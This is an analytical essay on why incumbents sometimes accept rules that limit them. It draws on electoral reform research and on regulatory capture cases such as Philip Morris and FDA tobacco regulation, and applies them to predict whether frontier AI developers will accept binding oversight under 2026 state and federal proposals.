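# When Those Who Benefit from the Rules Agree to Change Them: Evidence from Elections and Industry, and What It Predicts for Frontier AI Developers

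## Why incumbents rarely change rules that favour them, and the rules on frontier AI today

A self-limiting reform is a rule change that the people who benefit from the old rules accept even though they expect to lose some of their advantage. Such reforms are hard to explain because the people able to change a rule are usually the people it put in power. An incumbent is an actor that benefits from the present rules and has the power to keep or change them. A governing party owes its majority to the electoral law and would need that majority to amend it. A leading firm that does well under light regulation has the money, lawyers and technical knowledge to argue for keeping it light. A party can often change the rules with its own votes, while a firm has to work through legislators.

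Elections supply the clearest cases, since one can count the stakes in seats. Under plurality rule, the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its seat and everyone else gets nothing. Under proportional representation, parties get seats roughly in line with their votes. Suppose three parties contest five districts with 100 voters in each:

| | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
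| District 1 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| District 2 | 42 | 38 | 20 |
| District 3 | 44 | 36 | 20 |
| District 4 | 40 | 36 | 24 |
| District 5 | 29 | 50 | 21 |
| All votes | 200 | 195 | 105 |
| Seats under plurality rule | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Seats under proportional representation | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Party A has two fifths of the votes, but plurality rule gives it four of the five seats in parliament. If its members voted for proportional representation, they would give up two of those seats and their majority. Party C strongly wants the change but can't vote for it because it has no seats.

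The political scientists Rahat and Hazan (2009), in *The Determinants of Electoral Reform*, point out that self-interest supports two opposite expectations. Winners would be expected to leave the rules alone because they won under them, but also to keep adjusting the rules because they have the power to make their next victory larger or their next defeat smaller. A reform that limits the incumbent's own advantage fits neither expectation.

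### How often electoral systems change

In 1980 the political scientist Richard Katz judged major electoral reform in a stable democracy "unlikely" unless the nation seemed close to collapse, and in 1984 Dieter Nohlen called fundamental changes "rare". Renwick quotes both in *The Politics of Electoral Reform* and counts six major reforms in established democracies since 1980, in only four countries. France changed its system in 1985 and changed it back in 1986, Italy reformed in 1993 and 2005, New Zealand in 1993, and Japan in 1994.

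*Changing the Rules of the Game* (Riera, 2013), a study of 60 democracies between 1945 and 2010, gives a much higher figure. More than 33% of the world's democracies changed the formula for electing their national legislatures in the last two decades of that period. A similar share changed other parts of the system, such as the number of seats per district or the share of votes a party needs to win any seats.

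Most of the gap comes from definitions. Renwick sorts electoral systems into fourteen types and counts a reform only when a country changes the type it uses for its lower house. He includes only countries that have been democracies since at least 1962. Riera's 60 countries include younger democracies, where Renwick thinks reform is unsurprising because the institutions have not yet settled.

Neither count separates out self-limiting reforms. President Mitterrand's Socialists brought in proportional representation in 1985 because they were about to lose an election and wanted to lose fewer seats. Renwick finds that the pursuit of power explains both French reforms and, less easily, Italy's in 2005, but not the other three, in New Zealand, Japan and Italy in 1993. In New Zealand, two large parties had long dominated under plurality rule, and the new system forced them to compete with smaller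 rivals. In Japan, several of the parties that backed reform expected it to hurt their chances of winning seats. Italy moved away from proportional representation in 1993, just when its old parties were in danger of collapse and had most reason to want it. That leaves three candidates for self-limiting reform among the established democracies in about thirty years.

### Seven barriers, and the number of people who can say no

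Rahat and Hazan explain this scarcity with seven barriers that reformers have to pass. The first is procedure. Reformers must win every vote along the way, so a single defeat is enough to keep the old rules. The threshold for passing a reform can decide the result by itself. In British Columbia, 57% of voters backed a new system, but it failed because the rules required 60%. New Zealand adopted its reform with about 53%. In Italy in 1999, 91.5% of those voting wanted to abolish the remaining proportional seats, but the referendum failed because turnout was 49.6% and the rules required 50%. Procedure can also stop a government from changing the rules in its own favour. Ireland's governing party, Fianna Fáil, twice passed a law replacing proportional representation with plurality rule, in 1959 and 1968, and voters rejected it both times.

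Three more barriers concern how well an electoral system suits its country. People may regard an old system as part of their political tradition. It may fit the structure of society, as proportional representation fits a country with deep religious or ethnic divisions. Or it may still work well enough that reformers have little to complain about. These barriers are weaker than they look, since New Zealand, one of the oldest democracies in the world, changed its system anyway. They also explain little about when reform happens. Rahat and Hazan note that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands all heard strong arguments against their electoral systems and kept them.

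The last three barriers come from the actors' own calculations. Parties have vested interests in the system that elected them. In a coalition government, partners with different interests have to agree. And a majority may want change but not agree on a replacement, so the old system survives.

How much these barriers matter depends on the number of veto players, the actors whose agreement a rule change needs. Rahat and Hazan argue that reform is most likely at two extremes. At one, a single veto player, such as a party with a parliamentary majority and no referendum to face, can change the system whenever it wants. At the other, power is spread among so many actors that none can block reform alone. Ordinary democratic politics falls in between, with a handful of actors who can each stop a proposal, and reform usually fails.

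Rahat and Hazan, following Renwick, list five cases in France and Italy in which a ruling majority imposed a new electoral system to improve its own results. They list four others, all in the early 1990s, that passed against the wishes of the political elite in Italy, New Zealand, Japan and, arguably, Israel. Reforms that limit those in power therefore happen almost entirely where no single actor can refuse them. Nine cases are too few to firmly support a general rule, though, and one of them is doubtful by Rahat and Hazan's own account.

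### What binds frontier developers in December 2026

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are incumbents in the sense above because they do well under the present rules and have some power to keep them. Legislatures and governments hold the formal vetoes. For developers, a self-limiting reform would mean accepting binding oversight, in which an outside body enforces legal duties and can penalise a developer or stop a model. Voluntary commitments, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 20 leading companies signed in May 2024, do not count.

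In the United States, the binding rules come mostly from the states. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and colleagues called their own measures the "three strongest" state laws of this type so far: New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is the fullest comparison of these laws with the European Union's AI Act. All of them require a developer to write a safety framework describing the severe harms its models might cause and what the company will do to prevent them. The developer must publish a version of the framework, assess each model's risks and take measures to reduce them. SB 53 and RAISE apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic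 operations by companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU law's heaviest duties (evaluating the model, assessing and reducing risks, reporting incidents and securing the model against theft) begin at a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the EU's AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet those duties.

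The laws differ most in who checks the developer's work and how fast it must report an incident:

| Law | Outside evaluation | Time limit for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (signed September 2025) | Optional; the developer says whether it used any | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Optional; the developer says whether it used any | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
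| Illinois SB 315 (enacted 2026) | Compulsory | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| EU AI Act (enacted 2024), with its Code of Practice | Expected under the Code, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Under the three state laws, a state can penalise a developer for breaking its duties but cannot block a model's release. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS found no such requirement in any of the newer state bills. The EU has more power on paper, because Article 93 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission may fine a provider that does not comply. This power applies to models already on the market, so it is not a system of approval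 before release.

No federal statute imposes comparable duties. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, describes the position as "zero requirement of federal oversight", which is right about statutes written for AI but understates what the government can do. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to cut off non-US citizens from Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. An executive order the same month set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models. The government can therefore restrict a model under export law without an agreed test of when a model is too dangerous to release.

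### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would provide such a test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties. By early September it had not advanced beyond referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The July text sorts developers into three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents, including theft of the model and loss of control over it. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo a yearly audit that checks only whether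 it followed that framework.

The bill adds a stricter requirement for "very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A private verification body, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the framework itself is good enough. King supports the bill but sees a gap in this tier. A company must meet both thresholds, so a laboratory that spent far more than $10 billion before it sold anything would fall outside it.

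The strongest provision is an emergency power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk that the model would contribute to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

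In return, the July text included preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the same subject. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reporting, and the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Developers would get one set of rules across the country, but would have to accept that a federal official could switch a model off.

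That exchange has since broken down. Trahan published a summary of an updated bill on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, and the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discusses it alongside two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, and the MONITOR Act. All three would let the government block a dangerous model, and none would preempt stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release. SAFE would let a federal agency limit how fast a developer's models improve. This is a form of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. As of early December 2026, all three were still proposals.

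### What developers gain from the present rules

Developers benefit mainly because they still decide whether to release a model. They also choose most of the standard that state laws hold them to, since each company writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds for unacceptable risk. Compliance costs them little. CSIS observes that the bills that became law were modest and matched what the industry was already doing, while more demanding bills failed.

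The rules allow a good deal of poor practice. CSIS cites the 2025 index of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A company can publish a thin framework and still comply with the law in California and New York, neither of which requires an outsider to assess it.

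Still, developers have reasons to be dissatisfied. They face different duties in different states and in Europe, and the June export order showed that Washington can cut off a model's users without any procedure designed for AI. A developer might prefer a national law for those reasons alone. It would lose the most if an outsider could delay or stop a model, much as Party A would lose its majority under proportional representation.

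Incumbents in parliaments and industry have conceded points that mattered to them, and there are six main explanations. They may think the change will help them, like a party that expects to lose and wants a system that will limit its losses. A large firm may welcome a costly rule because it costs smaller rivals more. Voters, courts or governments may make refusing worse for incumbents than conceding. A scandal, failure or accident may discredit the old rules so badly that few people will defend them. The decision may pass to somebody else, such as an independent commission or a citizens' assembly, whose members are ordinary people chosen largely by lot. Rivals may each accept a limit on themselves if it binds all the others.

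## Seat maximisation: incumbents change the rules when they expect to gain

Seat maximisation is the theory that parties support whichever electoral system they expect to give them the most seats. A seat-maximising party compares the seats it would win at the next election under each set of rules and ignores the seats it holds today. If it expects to lose its current advantage anyway, its best choice may be a reform that looks self-limiting when judged by its present seats.

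### Motive and votes

The political scientist Kenneth Benoit stated the theory most precisely in *Models of electoral system change* (2003). He argued that electoral law changes when a coalition of parties has enough power to pass an alternative under which every member expects to win more seats. Without such a coalition, the existing law stays in place, even if it is unfair.

Take a parliament of 100 seats that uses plurality rule. Party A has 60 seats, party B has 35 and party C has 5.

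| | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats now | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| **If voters repeat their last choices** | | | |
| Share of votes | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Seats under plurality rule | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Seats under proportional representation | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| **If new polls are right** | | | |
| Share of votes | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| Seats under plurality rule | 25 | 55 | 20 |
| Seats under proportional representation | 34 | 38 | 28 |

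If voters repeat their last choices, proportional representation would move 15 seats from A to C and leave B's total unchanged. Only C wants the change, and it has five votes in parliament, so the rules stay the same.

Then the polls move, and plurality rule, which used to inflate A's share, would now cut A to 25 seats and give B a majority. Proportional representation would leave A with 34. A would gain nine seats from reform and C would gain eight. Together they hold 65 of the current seats, so they vote to abolish the rule that made A dominant. They have to do this before the election, because afterwards A and C would have only 45 seats and B could block them.

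Real parties don't know which forecast to believe. Suppose A thinks the polls are right with probability *p*, and that otherwise people will vote as they did last time. It then expects 60 − 35*p* seats under plurality rule and 45 − 11*p* under proportional representation, so switching raises its expected seats only if *p* is above 0.625. A party that cares only about expected seats will therefore keep the old rules until it is fairly sure of losing, and by then it may have little time to change them.

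Parties' ability to change the rules depends on the number of veto players. A could change an ordinary law alone with its 60 seats, but A and C together might fail even with 65 if they also had to win a referendum. Among 19 advanced industrial democracies after the Second World War, the chance of reform depended substantially on how strictly the constitution specified the electoral rules, how united each party was, and how much the bargaining parties differed in size.

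### New voters, new parties

The theory has been most successful in explaining why most of continental Europe adopted proportional representation in the first two decades of the twentieth century. The political scientist Stein Rokkan had argued that universal suffrage brought in masses of working-class voters, and that the old parties most threatened by them wanted proportional representation to protect themselves. Boix (1999), in *Setting the Rules of the Game*, noted that this account does not explain why Britain, which also adopted universal suffrage and had a rising workers' party, kept plurality rule.

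Boix argues that the old parties' choice depended on how strong the new party was and on whether one of the old parties clearly led the others. In his model, voters are spread evenly along a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. At first only those between 0.5 and 1 can vote. The Liberals stand at 0.65 and the Conservatives at 0.85, and they split the vote equally. Then everyone gains the vote, and a Socialist party enters just to the right of 0.35. It wins about half of all votes, and the old parties win about a quarter each. Voters who fear the Socialists can't tell which old party to unite behind, so under plurality rule the Socialists would sweep the districts. Proportional representation would hold them to about half the seats, so both old parties want it.

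Now suppose that the Liberals stand at 0.75 and have a clear lead over the Conservatives. Conservative voters see that only the Liberals have a chance of beating the Socialists, so they switch to the Liberals. The Liberals can expect to absorb their old rival and then shift toward the centre to regain parliament, so they have no reason to give up plurality rule. Boix believes that something like this happened in Britain, with the Conservatives as the dominant party.

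Many countries on the continent held elections in two rounds, but this did not solve the problem. Voters could learn from the first round whom to support in the second, but two evenly matched old parties would each have a one-in-two chance of missing the second round and losing all their seats. Even a slightly cautious party would prefer proportional representation to that risk.

Britain's parties also changed their positions as the theory predicts. Until 1921 most Labour MPs favoured proportional representation. By 1923–24, when Labour had established its lead over the Liberals, an overwhelming majority of its MPs opposed proportional representation. The Liberals took up the cause only after Labour had overtaken them (Walter and Emmenegger, *Electoral reform*). A change of principle might explain one of these reversals, but it is unlikely to explain both, because they happened just as the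 parties changed places.

Boix tested the argument by comparing the effective thresholds of 22 countries that had democratic governments between the two world wars. The effective threshold is roughly the share of the vote that gives a party an even chance of winning a seat. It is about 35% where each district elects one member and 0.75% in a district with 100 seats. Boix measured the threat to the old parties by multiplying the Socialist share of the vote by the effective number of other parties, a count that gives large parties more weight. Countries where the threat was greater had lower thresholds. With four non-Socialist parties, a Socialist vote of 20% lowers the predicted threshold from 31.5% to 22%. Germany had a Socialist vote of 34% and effectively six other parties just before the First World War, and in 1919 it adopted a system with a threshold of 1.84%.

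Threat and a country's land area together account for 61% of the variation in thresholds. That is a strong result for 22 cases, but land area explains part of it. Large countries tended to keep high thresholds, which Boix attributes to federalism, because it lets concentrated minorities, such as French speakers in Quebec, win representation without proportional elections. Cusack, Iversen and Soskice (2007) wrote that specialists uniformly accepted the account that Rokkan began and Boix formalised. They disputed it themselves, linking electoral systems to the type of capitalism each country had developed.

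### The large prefer the small

Colomer, in *The Strategy and History of Electoral System Choice*, summed up the same logic as "the large prefer the small and the small prefer the large". Large parties prefer small assemblies and districts with few seats, which shut out competitors, while small parties prefer large assemblies and districts with many seats, which let them in. Political scientists usually treat the electoral system as a cause of the number of parties, but Colomer argues that existing parties also choose the system.

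Colomer tested this on 154 choices of electoral system in 94 countries since the nineteenth century. As expected, most changes were toward systems that let more parties in, and changes were more likely where there were already many parties. Sweden's Conservative government, for example, introduced universal suffrage and proportional representation together in 1907, under threat from the rising Socialists. The political scientist Karen Remmer found a similar pattern in Latin America between 1978 and 2002, where incumbents who were losing support tended to make elections more proportional and those gaining support tended to do the opposite.

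The theory also explains moves away from proportional representation. *Strategic electoral rule choice under uncertainty* (Matakos and Xefteris, 2015) presents a mathematical model in which parties want office but can't be sure of the election result. If every large party has a good enough chance of winning, they all agree to a less proportional system, because each wants a chance to govern alone. The more votes they expect small parties to get, the less proportional the system they choose. In the example above, A and B would have reason to make such a deal if the polls put them level.

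Colomer also assumes that most parties are averse to risk, which Benoit's condition leaves out. Suppose A thinks the polls have an even chance of being right. It then expects 42.5 seats under plurality rule and 39.5 under proportional representation, so a pure seat-maximiser would keep plurality rule. A cautious party might still switch, because its worst result would be 34 seats instead of 25. This helps explain why a party might agree to a reform that reduces its expected number of seats.

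### Do reformers gain?

Changes to electoral law in Europe have mostly not helped the parties that made them, contrary to what we would expect if parties change the rules to help themselves. Across 30 European countries between 1960 and 2014, 84 of 319 elections followed a change to the electoral law. Most changes were modest, and only six moved a country between proportional, majoritarian and mixed systems.

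A party's seat bonus, its share of the seats minus its share of the votes, measures how far an electoral law favours it. At the next election, this bonus fell by an average of 1.37 percentage points for governing parties that had changed the law and 0.81 points for those that had not. Reformers also did worse in seats and were less likely to stay in government. Their gains were small compared with their losses. The largest gain was 7.4 points, after a reform in Slovakia in 1994, and the largest loss was 22 points, after Lithuania changed its law in 1999 and 2000.

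Part of this poor record comes from how it is measured. A party that changes the law because it is about to lose will usually do badly afterwards, but it might have done worse without the change. Party A, for example, starts with 60% of the seats from 45% of the votes, a bonus of 15 points. After the reform it has 34% of both, so its bonus has fallen by 15 points and the reform appears to have hurt it. Under plurality rule, the same votes would have won it 25% of the seats, and its bonus would have fallen by 24 points. The French Socialists' 1985 reform is a real case, and their loss of 15.6 points is one of the largest recorded.

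Controlling for the votes each party won at the next election removes some of this distortion. The effect of reform on the bonus remains negative but is no longer statistically significant. This result doesn't refute the theory, but it doesn't support it either. Parties that choose rules for their own benefit, and choose well, should do better than governing parties that lost similar numbers of votes without changing the rules, and there is no sign that the reforming parties did.

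### The Swiss cantons and the fine print

Switzerland's cantons, the member states of its federation, at first seem to be an exception to the theory. They adopted proportional representation over several decades, from Geneva in 1892 to Schaffhausen in 1952, and in many of them large multiparty majorities supported it. Some of those supporters belonged to parties that plurality or majority rule had kept in power. Belgium's Catholic Party and Norway's Liberals and Conservatives also supported proportional representation at the national level, even though the existing rules had kept them in power.

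Walter and Emmenegger collected data on when each canton adopted proportional representation and how it designed the new system. The more seats the strongest party held, the later the canton made the change, so dominant parties did defend the rules that favoured them. Religious diversity, ethnic diversity and the strength of the Socialists made no difference to the timing. The finding on the Socialists counts against Boix's theory.

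When dominant parties did support the change, they wrote its details, of which the number of seats in each district matters most. Suppose a district votes 45% for A, 35% for B and 20% for C, and allocates its seats by the D'Hondt method. This method divides each party's votes by one, two, three and so on, and gives the seats to the highest results. With ten seats, A wins five, B three and C two. With three seats, A wins two, B wins one and C wins none. Both systems count as proportional, but the second gives A two thirds of the seats.

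Walter and Emmenegger measured how many votes an opposition party needed in the median-sized district to threaten the dominant party's majority. This barrier was systematically higher where the dominant party had backed the reform. Dominant parties that backed reform lost few seats at the first election under the new rules, and a few gained seats. Dominant parties lost many seats when reform passed without their support, typically through a temporary majority of opposition parties or a popular vote on a proposal that parliament could not amend.

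The apparent exceptions in Switzerland fit the theory well when examined in detail. They also suggest testing any supposed act of self-restraint by checking who drafted it and how much the drafter lost. *Partisan districting and the adoption of proportional representation* (Emmenegger and Walter, 2023) studies another way parties could protect themselves, which was to contain new rivals under majoritarian rules by drawing district boundaries in their own favour. A party that can do that has less need of proportional representation.

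### Errors of expectation

Seat maximisation requires parties to forecast both how people will vote and how a new law will turn those votes into seats, and many have done this badly. In a paper with "strategic fools" in its title, Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman studied the choice of electoral rules under extreme uncertainty, as in new democracies. Parties in these countries generally knew what they wanted but could not tell which law would achieve it.

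Polish parties made several such mistakes after communist rule ended. The 1991 election used very proportional rules, and 29 parties won seats in the 460-seat lower house. Parliament then passed a law that denied seats to parties with less than 5% of the national vote and alliances with less than 8%. In 1993, most parties in the outgoing governing coalition failed to unite and fell below these thresholds. About a third of voters backed parties that won no seats, and two parties with a combined 36% of the vote took 303 seats.

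In 2001 Poland's right-wing government, heading for defeat, supported a new formula for allocating seats that was less generous to the largest party. The formula worked against the front-runner, the Democratic Left Alliance, which finished 15 seats short of a majority. The government's own alliance missed the 8% threshold and won no seats. Colomer cites Poland as a country whose parties learned from their mistakes and gradually refined their choices. By 2001 the parties understood the formulas better, but some still misjudged their own popularity.

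The theory concerns what parties expect, so a party that miscalculates can still be trying to maximise its seats. This makes the theory too easy to defend, because one can explain almost any reform by assuming that its supporters expected to gain. A proper test needs evidence from before the vote of what parties expected, such as polls, forecasts or what party leaders told each other. Where such evidence exists, as in Britain in the 1920s and France in 1985, it supports the theory quite well.

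The European figures give little support to a second reply, that parties in settled democracies know more and make fewer mistakes. Governing parties in old democracies did no better from their reforms than those in new ones. Parties that passed a reform in the last year before an election, when forecasts should be most reliable, did no better than those that passed one earlier.

### Why so few parties take the gain

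Uncertainty also keeps parties from acting at all. If every governing party changed the law whenever it expected to benefit, established democracies would have had far more than the six major reforms Renwick counted since 1980. *Party Preferences and Electoral Reform* (Pilet and Bol, 2011) examined the positions of 84 parties in 13 debates on electoral reform and found that risk stopped parties from supporting even changes that would have helped them.

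Parties that were dissatisfied with the current system were more willing to risk a reform from which they expected to gain. Expected seat gains affected a party's support for reform only if it had spent more than 40% of the previous 25 years in opposition. A party that has usually governed under the old rules tends to keep them, even when it expects to gain seats from a change.

Seat maximisation therefore describes parties that have had little power better than it describes incumbents, whose consent reform usually needs. The finding also suggests that incumbents will tend to act late, when defeat is close and the old rules no longer feel safe. One can keep the theory by assuming that parties also want to avoid risk, as Colomer does, but then predicting what a party will do requires knowing how cautious it is as well as how many seats it expects.

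### Power is more than seats

Italy's governing centre-right coalition, Silvio Berlusconi's House of Freedoms, changed the electoral law in December 2005, four months before an election. The new law replaced a mixed system with proportional representation plus a large seat bonus for the coalition that won the most votes. It also used closed lists, so party leaders decided the order in which their candidates won seats. Bull and Newell (2009), in *Still the Anomalous Democracy?*, describe the change as tampering with the electoral system. During the campaign, Roberto Calderoli, the minister behind the law, called it a *porcata*, roughly a pig's dinner, and admitted that its purpose was to make a centre-left victory harder.

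The motive was plainly self-interest, but Renwick, Hanretty and Hine (2009), in *Partisan self-interest and electoral reform*, argue that it can't be reduced to seats. Electoral systems affect many things that give politicians power, and coalition partners may want different ones. A small partner may want to run under its own name and keep its bargaining strength. A party leader may want control over the party's candidates, which closed lists provide. A coalition that expects to lose may care most about making its rival's majority too thin to govern with. In the worked example, party A has a reason to prefer proportional representation apart from its nine extra seats. With 34 seats it could form a government with C, while under plurality rule B would govern alone.

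The House of Freedoms was hurt by its own law. The centre-left won the vote for the lower house by about 25,000 votes out of 38 million, and so received the bonus. Pasquino (2007) suggests that the House of Freedoms might have won under the old law. According to Floridia (2007), even the new law's drafters considered it a complete failure. The House of Freedoms did have one success, since the centre-left's margin in the upper house was only two seats, and its government collapsed within two years.

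It seems better to keep the theory about seats and accept that it misses some cases than to answer Renwick and colleagues by replacing seats with power in general. The broader theory would cover their Italian case, but it would lose much of the precision that makes Benoit's condition useful. Anyone can count seats, but office, control over candidates and trouble for a rival have no common unit, and an analyst who can choose among them after the event can always find one that the reformer was pursuing. Even the broader theory has trouble explaining New Zealand, Japan and Italy in 1993, where other causes mattered more.

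### The prediction for frontier developers

For a frontier developer, the nearest equivalent of seats is its expected earnings and expected freedom to train and release models. Seat maximisation predicts that a developer will accept binding oversight when it expects to do better under the new rules than under the present ones. As with party A, a developer's current lead matters only if it expects to keep that lead.

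This prediction is usually pessimistic. A company that expects to grow quickly under light regulation has no reason to let an outside body stop its models, and the evidence on parties suggests that it would hesitate even if it expected a small gain. The prediction changes for a developer that sees its position getting worse, perhaps because it is falling behind a rival. A developer may also expect the government to restrict its models anyway, as Washington did to Anthropic's in June 2026, and prefer a law that at least provides for a hearing. A rule that burdens competitors more than the developer would also count as a gain, although a separate theory covers that possibility.

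The electoral cases suggest that developers' positions will follow their prospects. A company that overtakes its rivals is likely to become less supportive of regulation, as Labour became less supportive of proportional representation. Developers that support a law will probably also try to write its details, such as the spending level at which duties begin or the choice of who checks a safety framework. The Swiss cantons show how much a dominant party can limit its losses this way. And because companies misjudge the future as parties do, some will support rules that end up hurting them.

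The comparison is limited because Party A could pass its own reform, whereas a developer has no votes in Congress. A developer's expected gains can predict which side it will lobby for, but whether the law passes depends on what legislators expect to gain. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a leading developer that expected to stay ahead under the present rules but still backed a law that let an outsider stop its models, and left the drafting to others.

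## Regulation as an advantage: why large firms sometimes ask for it

A rule that costs a firm money can still leave it better off if its competitors lose more. Economists have used this idea since the 1970s to explain why companies that usually fight regulation sometimes ask for it. On this view, incumbents usually support a rule to gain an advantage, whatever reasons they give in public.

### How a costly rule can pay

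The economist George Stigler provided the starting point in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as something that industries buy from politicians with votes and money. In return, a government can pay subsidies, keep new firms out, hold back substitutes for the industry's products or help fix prices. Industries tend to get their way because each firm has a lot at stake, while the cost to each customer is too small to be worth fighting.

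One of Stigler's tests concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers had more trucks, and in states where the railways mostly carried freight over long distances, over which trucks still competed poorly. Regulatory capture is now the usual name for this kind of outcome, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

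Stigler's theory explains why an industry might want regulation, but it is less clear about why one firm would back a rule its competitors oppose. Steven Salop and David Scheffman addressed this in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). When a rule makes production more expensive for smaller firms, they charge more or sell less, and the leading firm can raise its price without losing customers. The leader profits if its price rises by more than its average cost. Unlike a price war, in which the leader loses money until its rivals give up, raising rivals' costs can be profitable from the start, even if every rival survives.

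Rules with a fixed cost suit a large firm best. Suppose every company in an industry has to spend $20 million a year on audits, lawyers and reports:

| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 4% |
| $50 million | 40% |

The largest firm recovers the cost of the rule if it can raise its prices by 0.1% without losing sales. It could also recover the cost from new customers, which would take $40 million in new sales if half of each extra dollar of sales is profit. That is 80% of the smallest firm's business, so crippling one such rival would hardly be worthwhile. With ten such rivals, the largest firm would need only 8% of their combined business. It would have no advantage if the rule cost every company the same share of revenue, such as 1%.

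Firms rarely get such rules by asking for an advantage openly. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described how they benefit from allies who want the same rules for moral reasons. Some American states made liquor shops close on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited by selling illegal liquor while the shops were shut. The two groups didn't have to meet to support the same law. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could defend in public, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping the law.

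The bootleggers' profits in Yandle's story don't prove the Baptists wrong about drinking, though the story leads people to suspect any firm that endorses a good cause. Whether a firm gains from a rule is a separate question from whether the rule does what it is supposed to do, and the answers differed between tobacco and ozone-depleting chemicals.

### Philip Morris and the FDA

In August 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes, arguing that nicotine is a drug and cigarettes are devices for delivering it. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, sued along with four other manufacturers. In March 2000, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA this power. Philip Morris then began asking Congress to do so.

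McDaniel and Malone's *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* traces this reversal through about 3,000 internal documents that came out after a legal settlement between the industry and 46 states. The idea was older than the court's decision. Anne Landman, writing for the watchdog site PRWatch, describes a confidential 23-page paper in which a company lawyer, Mark Berlind, recommended supporting regulation to preserve the status quo.

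Philip Morris said publicly that it wanted predictable rules, a message it chose after 12 focus groups found business motives more believable than moral ones. In March 2001, Steve Parrish, a senior executive, told the board that regulation would also help people see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company and end its isolation. In the company's polling, telling people that it favoured FDA regulation cut the share with an unfavourable view of it from 50% to 35%. Executives also thought that some regulation was inevitable, and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic one.

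The company's law firm drafted model legislation, and its lobbyists gave members of Congress wording for their bills. Its public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points for Representative Tom Davis in support of his bill, while Parrish was telling the *Washington Post* that the company did not back it. The company cared most about preserving a 1965 law that stopped states from requiring their own warning labels and that courts had read as blocking some lawsuits. When a Senate office drafted a repeal of that law, the chief lobbyist promised to do "everything in our power to kill this bill".

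The Senate passed a bill in 2004 but the House did not. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. R. J. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next-largest manufacturers, opposed it, and opponents nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. Philip Morris sold about half of the country's cigarettes, and limits on advertising and new products would make it harder for competitors to win its customers. Reynolds and Lorillard sued over the advertising limits within three months, but Philip Morris did not join them.

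The final law differed a good deal from what Philip Morris had asked for in 2001:

| Issue | What Philip Morris wanted | The 2009 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Text only, on a quarter of the pack | Half of the front and back, with pictures |
| Words such as "light" | Allowed | Banned |
| Nicotine | No power to remove it entirely | FDA can lower it, but not to zero |
| Products sold as less harmful | Judged by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged by the effect on the whole population |
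| State law | The 1965 limits on states kept | States cannot set their own product standards, but can restrict where and when companies advertise |

Philip Morris therefore got the regulator it wanted, with weaker terms on nicotine and on the states, but lost on warnings, descriptions and the test for new products. The law also made entry harder, because a cigarette that was not on sale by February 2007 needs the FDA's clearance, which favours established brands. Yet the first new cigarettes the agency cleared, in 2013, were Lorillard's. Fees based on market share fund the FDA's tobacco work, so Philip Morris pays the most, and this part of the cost gives it no advantage over small rivals. The company still had slightly less than half the market in 2022, so it seems to have protected its position without extending it.

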